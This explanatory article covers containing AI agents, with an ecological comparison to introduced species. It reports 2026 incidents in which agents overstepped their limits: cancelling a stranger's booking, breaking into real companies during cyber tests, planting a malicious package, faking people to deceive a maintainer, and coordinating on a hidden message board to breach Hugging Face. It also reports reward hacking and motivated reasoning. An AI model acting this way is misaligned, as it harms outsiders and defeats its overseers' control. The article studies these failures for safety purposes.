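# Containing AI agents that act beyond their assigned role, and what introduced species teach about it

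## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that someone has connected to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as write text. With a gym member's login, for example, an agent can open the booking page, reserve a class and put it in the member's calendar. Containing an agent means limiting which machines and accounts it can reach and how much of the internet it can use. The subject became urgent in 2026, when agents being tested broke into real organisations' computers. Plants and animals introduced to places where they had never lived before pose a problem with some of the same features, and ecologists have worked on it for much longer.

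### How an agent works

At the centre is a large language model, a program that takes text in and puts text out. On its own it can touch nothing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe what surrounds it. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. A scaffold adds particular tools, a memory or access to outside services. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, the result comes back, and the cycle repeats; without that loop, Reid and colleagues do not count a system as an agent at all. (By "plan" they mean output that would pass for planning if a person had produced it. They make no claim about what goes on inside.)

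Suppose a user asks an assistant for a place in a gym class that is already full. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes a line of text that names one of them, such as a web request for the class page. The harness sends that web request under the user's login and pastes the reply into the model's input. The reply shows that the user is fourth on the waiting list, and the model writes its next request, continuing a sequence that nobody programmed.

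Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) make the gym's server treat the agent's request as the member's own. Some designs therefore keep them away from the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop agent, Claude Cowork, whose code runs in a sealed-off virtual machine. The user's credentials stay outside it. The virtual machine gets a token with narrower rights that works for one session, and the user can lose that token without losing anything else.

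How much people still decide varies between systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect the program's flow. At higher levels, the model chooses which branch the program follows, then which tool to use and what inputs to give it. In a multi-step agent, the model also decides whether to continue, and people decide only which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues say the system alone has control.

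They think nobody should build the last kind, fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents that write and run their own code are now ordinary products, so by this definition only the constraints set by their makers keep them from being fully autonomous. Agents' access also keeps growing. Anthropic's engineers say that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give their model enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

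An agent may work in an open environment, one with outside people, shared services and other agents that the designer did not list in advance. Reid and colleagues contrast this with settings where one organisation runs every agent, or where several organisations have agreed to common rules. In an open environment, no central body governs, and an operator may not know who is behind the account their agent is dealing with, or whether it is a person. The tools' authorship is changing too. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. The share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Even a full inventory of an agent's surroundings would soon be out of date.

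### Overreach, escape and establishment

The gym assistant is a real case, reported by the Australian broadcaster ABC in August 2026. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the report. A man named Andrew had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, to book his gym classes. The agent first found a way to book several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym meant to allow. Andrew, who was fourth in line for a different class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent tested the idea by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation went through because the booking system's API (the interface through which other programs send it requests) did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*,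 it could not add the person back.

An agent's scope is the task, systems and kinds of action that its operator, here Andrew, meant to allow. Overreach is any action outside that scope, whether or not the agent crossed a technical barrier. People rarely write down exactly what they mean to allow, so they will disagree about borderline cases. Andrew did ask to be moved up, but he phrased it as a question about whether this was possible. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, treats the removal of another customer as something he had not explicitly approved.

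Reid and colleagues use the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach with its tools and permissions. Strangers' bookings were in the action space of Andrew's agent but outside its scope. An agent overreaches when it acts within its action space but outside its scope, which can happen without any software flaw. For example, an assistant that bought its user a premium membership to jump the queue would be overreaching with a payment card it was allowed to use.

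Escape is a narrower term. An agent escapes when its actions reach systems that a technical boundary was meant to keep it from. Andrew's agent was allowed to use the booking system and, as far as the reports show, never left it. The early bookings come closer to escape because the agent got round a limit, but that limit concerned dates, and getting round it gave the agent access to no new system. Suppose instead that Andrew had run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and had connected it only to the gym's website. If the agent had used a fault in the sandbox to enter the server of the gym's payment company, it would have escaped. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* recounts a broadly similar escape in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face,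 an AI platform.

"Escape" is also used more loosely, in a way that can mislead. Reid and colleagues call it "substrate escape" when an agent follows a link out of a governed marketplace onto the open web. If no barrier stood in its way, the agent has at most overreached.

An agent that has escaped may still depend entirely on its operator. The stolen data might be on the payment company's server, but the model still runs on hardware that Andrew, or a company he pays, keeps switched on, so the agent stops acting when he ends the session.

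A population is established once it sustains itself without further introductions or help from an operator. To become established, the gym assistant would need copies running on machines that Andrew does not control, a way to pay for or steal computing time, and new copies to replace those that people find and shut down. Reid and colleagues call this rogue replication. They also describe a milder failure, in which an operator stops a supervising agent but the helper agents it started keep running out of sight. These helpers are a nuisance and may be dangerous, but they are not established unless they replace their own losses.

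So an agent can overreach without escaping, and escape without establishing itself. Agents can also establish a population without first overreaching or escaping. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) are public. A person could rent a few servers, start an agent on such a model and instruct it to earn money and copy itself. If the copies came to sustain themselves, they would be an established population. They would not have escaped, because there was never a boundary, and at first they would not have overreached, because they were doing what their operator wanted.

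### What an agent leaves behind

Ending an agent's session does not remove its residue, which is the files, accounts, credentials and messages that it leaves behind and that later agents can use. If Andrew's assistant had saved a note that the gym's system lets anyone cancel anything, its next run could have started from that note, and so could any other agent with access to the folder. Anthropic's engineers worry that an attacker's instructions could get into an agent's saved memory and load again at every start. Agents can also leave residue without an attacker's involvement. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents left messages for later agents without any human direction.

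Rollback means returning the affected systems to an earlier state, or compensating for actions that cannot be reversed. Andrew's agent managed neither, partly because of a general problem that Reid and colleagues describe. Once an action takes effect in another organisation's system, the organisation that caused it cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy depends on how quickly people or courts act. One control they list is a cancellation window, a period in which the people responsible can withdraw before a commitment becomes binding. If the gym had held each cancellation for ten minutes and sent the member a message, the stranger would probably have kept the place.

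### Containment, alignment and misuse

Containment and alignment are two broad ways to keep an AI agent from doing harm. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, was writing about machines far cleverer than their makers, but the distinction also applies to a booking assistant. An aligned assistant would leave a stranger's reservation alone even if it were able to cancel it, whereas a contained one might try to cancel it but would be unable to.

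Misuse is also different, because a person directs the harm. If Andrew had told the assistant to clear the waiting list, it would have been acting within its scope, and the result would not have been overreach. Alignment might still help if the model refused. Anthropic's engineers distinguish user misuse from model misbehaviour, and add a third risk from outside attackers, who plant instructions in the web pages and files that an agent reads.

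Containment is attractive because it works much the same way whoever is at fault. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it. But training and automatic checks on the model's behaviour change only what an agent tends to do. Anthropic's engineers report that one such safeguard, the auto mode of the coding agent Claude Code, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run, so about one in six still gets through.

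They also describe an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so defences built around the user's wishes gave no reason to stop it. Blocking outgoing connections or denying the agent access to the file would have prevented the leak.

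Containing an agent makes it less useful. An assistant that cannot cancel reservations, for example, cannot cancel its user's own. Reid and colleagues recommend a small action space for simple, repetitive jobs such as processing claims, and accept that this makes the agent far less general. The operator also cannot always supply the missing limit. In the gym case, the missing check belonged in the gym's software. ASD therefore advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and advises organisations with online services to authenticate users properly and expect agents to find weaknesses quickly.

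### Introduced, established and invasive species

Ecologists call a species introduced if people moved it, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range. An introduced species has established when its population sustains itself without new arrivals or human care, and the term for agents comes from this usage. An invasive species is an introduced one that harms its new surroundings, though some ecologists use the word for any that spreads fast. A single parakeet that gets out of a window in London has escaped but will die without offspring, whereas a flock breeding in a London park has established. Wheat has grown on continents far from its origin for centuries but has not established there, because it still relies on farmers to sow it.

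Ecologists also separate deliberate release from accidental escape. Landowners released grey squirrels in Britain because they liked how they looked, while the organism that causes potato blight crossed the Atlantic by accident. Publishing a model's weights or setting an agent to work on the open internet is a deliberate release, while an agent breaking out of a sandbox is an accidental escape. People who release something deliberately can test it first, though the landowners who released the squirrels didn't take that chance.

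*The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, a 1958 book by the English ecologist Charles Elton, is the starting point for the modern study of biological invasions. It opens with what Elton calls ecological explosions, which are enormous increases in the numbers of a living thing, such as an influenza virus or the grey squirrel. He chose the word "explosion" because it suggests forces bursting out of control, and he hoped that people might learn to stop the next one or at least damp it down. Elton thought his generation was watching "one of the great historical convulsions of the world's fauna and flora", but most scientists took decades to agree. Research on invasions has since grown exponentially, and researchers still test his hypotheses.

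People compare the two subjects because in both, someone puts a thing into a setting that no one fully understands, and removing it gets harder with time. The landowners did not know what in an English wood would feed grey squirrels or limit their numbers, and Andrew did not know that the gym's system lacked a check on cancellations. A trapper can remove a dozen squirrels from one park, but not a few million from a whole country. An hour after the assistant's cancellation, the waiting list has moved on, so restoring one person may mean removing another. The comparison is limited because squirrels breed unprompted, while an assistant does not create another assistant by cancelling a booking. What ecologists know about how species become established can apply to agents only if agents can copy themselves and keep the copies running.

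## Why agents go beyond their assigned task

Most of the detailed evidence on why agents overreach comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026. In the usual test, called capture the flag, testers hide secret information (the flag) in a made-up company's network, and the agent has to break in and find it. Testers normally switch off the filters that stop a public model from helping with hacking, because they want to know the most the model can do. The agents were therefore allowed to break into the made-up company, but several broke into real ones. Testers keep full logs, including the reasoning a model writes out before each action, so researchers could look for the point where a run went wrong.

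### A connection that should have been closed

Anthropic has found four such incidents in its own testing, all in exercises built by an outside partner, the security company Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Anthropic's full assessment, published in September 2026, the four incidents comprise seven runs, because agents in four runs of one exercise attacked the same company. In each run, a single agent worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

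In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed a set of logs, and a fourth incident, from January, was found in them in August. A wider scan of about 481 million logs found nothing else as serious. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

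These models did escape, but by an open path, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw.

Google's Gemini also acted outside its test environment in May 2026, again in tests by Irregular. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the case from statements Google and Irregular gave to Reuters and The Guardian. The environment was supposed to be closed, but Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, one of which shared its name with the fictional target. Google said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases, though it was already inside by then. Meta has also confirmed an intrusion, as CNN reported in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026).

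An open connection lets an agent reach a stranger's server, but in two of Anthropic's incidents the agent went looking for one because the exercise had broken.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the flag impossible to capture. The model detected this and tried to end the task with the designated command, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it looked for other routes, got onto the internet and gained administrator rights on a stranger's machine, where it read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its text allowance.

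An internal research model at Anthropic reached a similar dead end when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the missing machine, concluded the internet it had found was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system belonging to an unrelated company. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic's researchers later replayed this run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four steps every time when the replay began at the moment it found its target gone. When the replay began later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time. Testers can add this option in a sentence or two, but it works best before the agent has begun to improvise.

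### Scope that nobody stated

Anthropic did not specify in any of its prompts which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After some 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. It reasoned that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the exercise, though unlike the research model, it never took the company for a simulation.

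Anthropic's researchers stopped the log at various points and questioned the model. It said that the company was real in 89% of its answers, and that it had authorisation to access the system in 75%. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it always acknowledged that its actions were not permitted. But in replays of key moments, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

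This model mostly stayed within its scope when the scope was stated. In the unedited replays, it went on to interact with the real company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

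Outside a test, the operator often doesn't know that such a note is needed. Andrew didn't tell his gym assistant to leave other members' bookings alone, because he had no idea it could touch them. In the dozens of breaches that Axios reviewed, agents improvised ways to meet the objectives people gave them, sometimes in ways those people had never imagined. Nobody can list every forbidden means, so operators will always have to rely on the agent to judge part of its scope sensibly.

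### Evidence read in favour of carrying on

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. To reach its fictional target, the model planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the run getting an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

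Early in the run, the model had considered that all this might be real, and wrote that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because, Anthropic reports, the clocks on the systems showed the year 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as a sign of staging. When real security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors.

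Mythos 5 could read the evidence better than it did during the run. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each reply from the run's outside systems, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions.

To test whether the misreading drove the attack, the researchers used resampling. They cut the log of a run just before an action of interest. They change something in the text before the cut, such as a server's reply, and let the model continue from there many times, with another model simulating the outside world's responses. Then they compare how often the model takes the action with how often it does so from the unedited log. If a false belief drove the attack, correcting that belief should stop it.

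Stronger signs that the internet was real mostly did not stop Mythos 5 from acting outside the sandbox. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, they raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one continuation it noted that the site looked like either a real one or a very complete simulation, and added that it was "proceeding regardless". Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload in 22% of cases.

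A reminder of the task's scope had a strong effect that soon wore off. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it took three steps in between. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The replays may exaggerate the pattern, because they start from a log that already contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, and the model may partly be continuing that behaviour.

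It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 "believed" its own account. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers presented their question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading a model's internal activity also found weak hints of doubts that it had not written down, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 also took most of the out-of-scope actions in a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in all, and AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both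 in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

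One agent also left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic, by contrast, found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal anything in its four incidents.

AISI's agents overreached by deceiving a volunteer programmer, which was no part of their task, but they did not escape. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would show what a capable human attacker might do. No technical boundary was meant to keep them away from GitHub, and no agent tried to break through the boundary between the test machines and AISI's internal systems.

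AISI attributes the behaviour to several of the causes already described. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it had no permitted solution. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. Neither point explains the behaviour by itself, and in some runs the agent did the same thing even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

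A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined the agent's reasoning in an entirely simulated environment. When an agent runs for a long time, its log becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Once they had added about four, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

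Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Ordinary incompetence ought to produce mistakes in both directions, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes than Mythos 5 did, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. The researchers think the models' drive to complete the task biased their reasoning, but they say this is difficult to establish.

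### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that satisfies the grader without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking, gets the same reward as one that does the job. A model may also learn to keep trying after an honest attempt has failed, because giving up usually scores nothing.

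An Anthropic experiment links such training to overreach fairly directly. The company had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

Training can also teach a model to stop at an obstacle. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it showed only a small decline on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake. It later took a half-trained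 Mythos 5 that averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, and trained it further with a wider set of such tasks. The average fell to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic has not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, in which the model seems to deceive itself. If the training tasks had steadily rewarded this reasoning, its rate should have risen during training, but Anthropic searched the logs and found that it did not. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about the surroundings, which were mock websites and applications. Anthropic suspects that a model trained largely in simulated surroundings may come to assume, when in doubt, that everything is simulated.

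*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a stranger case from outside such security tests. During reinforcement learning, an agent began mining cryptocurrency on the team's computers and opened a connection to an outside machine. A firewall alerted the team. Nobody had asked for mining, and the team considered it a side effect of training. Persistence explains this case less well than it explains the intrusions, because it is hard to see how mining would help the agent finish the programming work it was learning to do.

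### How often newer models overreach

Seven runs at Anthropic and ten at AISI are too few to estimate a rate, so both organisations built simulated versions. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. An action counts as severely harmful if the agent fakes an identity, plants something malicious, deceives a person or breaks into an outsider's system. Anthropic also set ordinary software and data-engineering tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios modelled on the AISI incident and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. In the results below, the first two columns are Anthropic's and the last is AISI's.

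| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has the worst result of these four models in every column. The ranking is much more dependable than the figures themselves. Opus 5 overreached in 31% of runs in one test of hacking and 1% in another, partly because Anthropic's test uses an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had also written that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. The runs were simulations, so the models were right, and it is hard to know how much to hold that inference against them.

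Another possible explanation for the newer Anthropic models' low figures is that the models recognised they were being tested and behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, while its successors did much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

OpenAI's models have moved in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. AISI, which tested Astra before its public release, also describes the increase in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so the 32% figure may overstate how often it would do this on a real network.

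Anthropic's sandbox test also covered four models that are not in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56%, Opus 4.7 in 48% and Sonnet 5 in 26%. Even among Anthropic's own models, the rates range from 0% to 70%. Probing a sandbox is usually less serious than attacking a stranger, and a model that often does the first may do the second less often. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, but it did something severely harmful in only 27% of the capture-the-flag runs.

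### Configuration or motive

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It had told its models that they were offline, and they had drawn an arguably reasonable conclusion. In September, the company changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

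In the July account, the research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. Resampling also weakened this evidence. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of continuations, though it might have stopped later in others.

There is still a good case for blaming configuration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* takes this view, saying that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the filters on its public models would have blocked the three it examined in depth. Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how the research model and Opus 4.7 behaved. Not every tester has found such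 incidents. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported after a first scan of its own tests that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

In the opposing argument, "motive" means a disposition to finish the task even if it harms other people, not malice. Neither Anthropic nor AISI found an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The best evidence for this disposition comes from tests that changed the model but kept the set-up, including the open connection, the same. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 overreached in about a fifth of its runs, and five other models did not overreach at all. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%.

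AISI's incident is especially hard to explain as a misconfiguration, because the connection was open by choice. Some of the prompts were faulty, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. The edited summaries showed that correcting its information didn't reliably help either. A misconfiguration can put a real company within an agent's reach, as it did in Anthropic's incidents, but whether the agent then attacks depends heavily on the model.

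For someone running a test, the configuration is still the first thing to fix, because a tester can close a connection in an afternoon and nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stops. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) takes much the same position, that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well. That advice is harder to follow outside a test, where an assistant like Andrew's needs access to a live system to do its job.

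## How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents had an open connection, but OpenAI's had to get through a barrier, so this is a clearer case of escape.

It is also the best documented. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI published a long technical report in August. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read the agents' logs. The researchers published their findings the same day as OpenAI's report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

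### A package store becomes a message board

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a software flaw that the agent must use to capture a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and didn't intend agents on different tasks to communicate.

Agents often need to install packages, ready-made pieces of software that normally come from the internet. To avoid connecting the sandboxes to the internet, OpenAI ran a package store on its own network, using a product called Artifactory. When an agent requested a package, the store fetched it. The store therefore had internet access that the agents lacked, and a great many agents used it with the same password.

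The trouble began in training, before the ExploitGym runs that led to the breach. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the store fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database deliberately left a note there, asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. From May 13, other agents came across such notes and added their own. In creating this first message board, the agents overreached but did not escape, because they used the password OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. By May 26, agents had escaped. Information on the board had helped them find a flaw that let them send requests through the store to the internet.

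On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test used another flaw to gain administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant any of this was.

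Late on July 4, the store broke down under the agents' heavy use. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline. By early on the morning of July 6, they had a rebuilt store running, had blocked the flaw that made agents administrators, and had withdrawn the shared password from new runs. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

### The second board and the breach

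Rebuilding the store had also erased the message board as a side effect. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and by that afternoon agents were exchanging messages again, this time by writing them in folder names.

The most important board started that evening. An agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that it could create folders that other agents would see, and used one to ask for ideas. It apparently did not know about a board agents had started several hours earlier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new one.

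On July 9, agents broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing service, and used it as a base with freer internet access. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The breach began early on July 11, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose secret credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of linked machines). They eventually ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

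Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect some outside process killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on July 16. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender pasting in attack code from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines.

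OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity around its package store, eleven days after agents had first reached the internet through the rebuilt version. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials on July 20 and learned that it already had. From this, OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. It made its role public the next day.

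OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning that models write out, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI has since used this incident to improve its monitors, so detecting it in hindsight is an easier test than detecting a new incident.

### Who took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on July 7. About 1,200 of them used the main board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters turned off.

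Only a small minority of the agents found the board, but most that found it went on to attack a real company. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically. Several ran experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. They also got in each other's way. One agent complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored its requests to pause.

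Anthropic's Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated when they were real. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often wrote that their actions were out of bounds. The investigators saw no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Better information about their surroundings would probably not have stopped agents that reasoned like this.

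Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. Both belonged to a group that was already using other people's credentials. A search of all the logs found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some wrote that they had no way to report the problem, but they didn't look for one.

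### Unsolvable tasks

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that some model had.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, though a task that nobody has solved may just be very hard. They did not plan this, but it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw can lead to the flag. Their estimate is higher than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag regardless of how an agent had obtained it.

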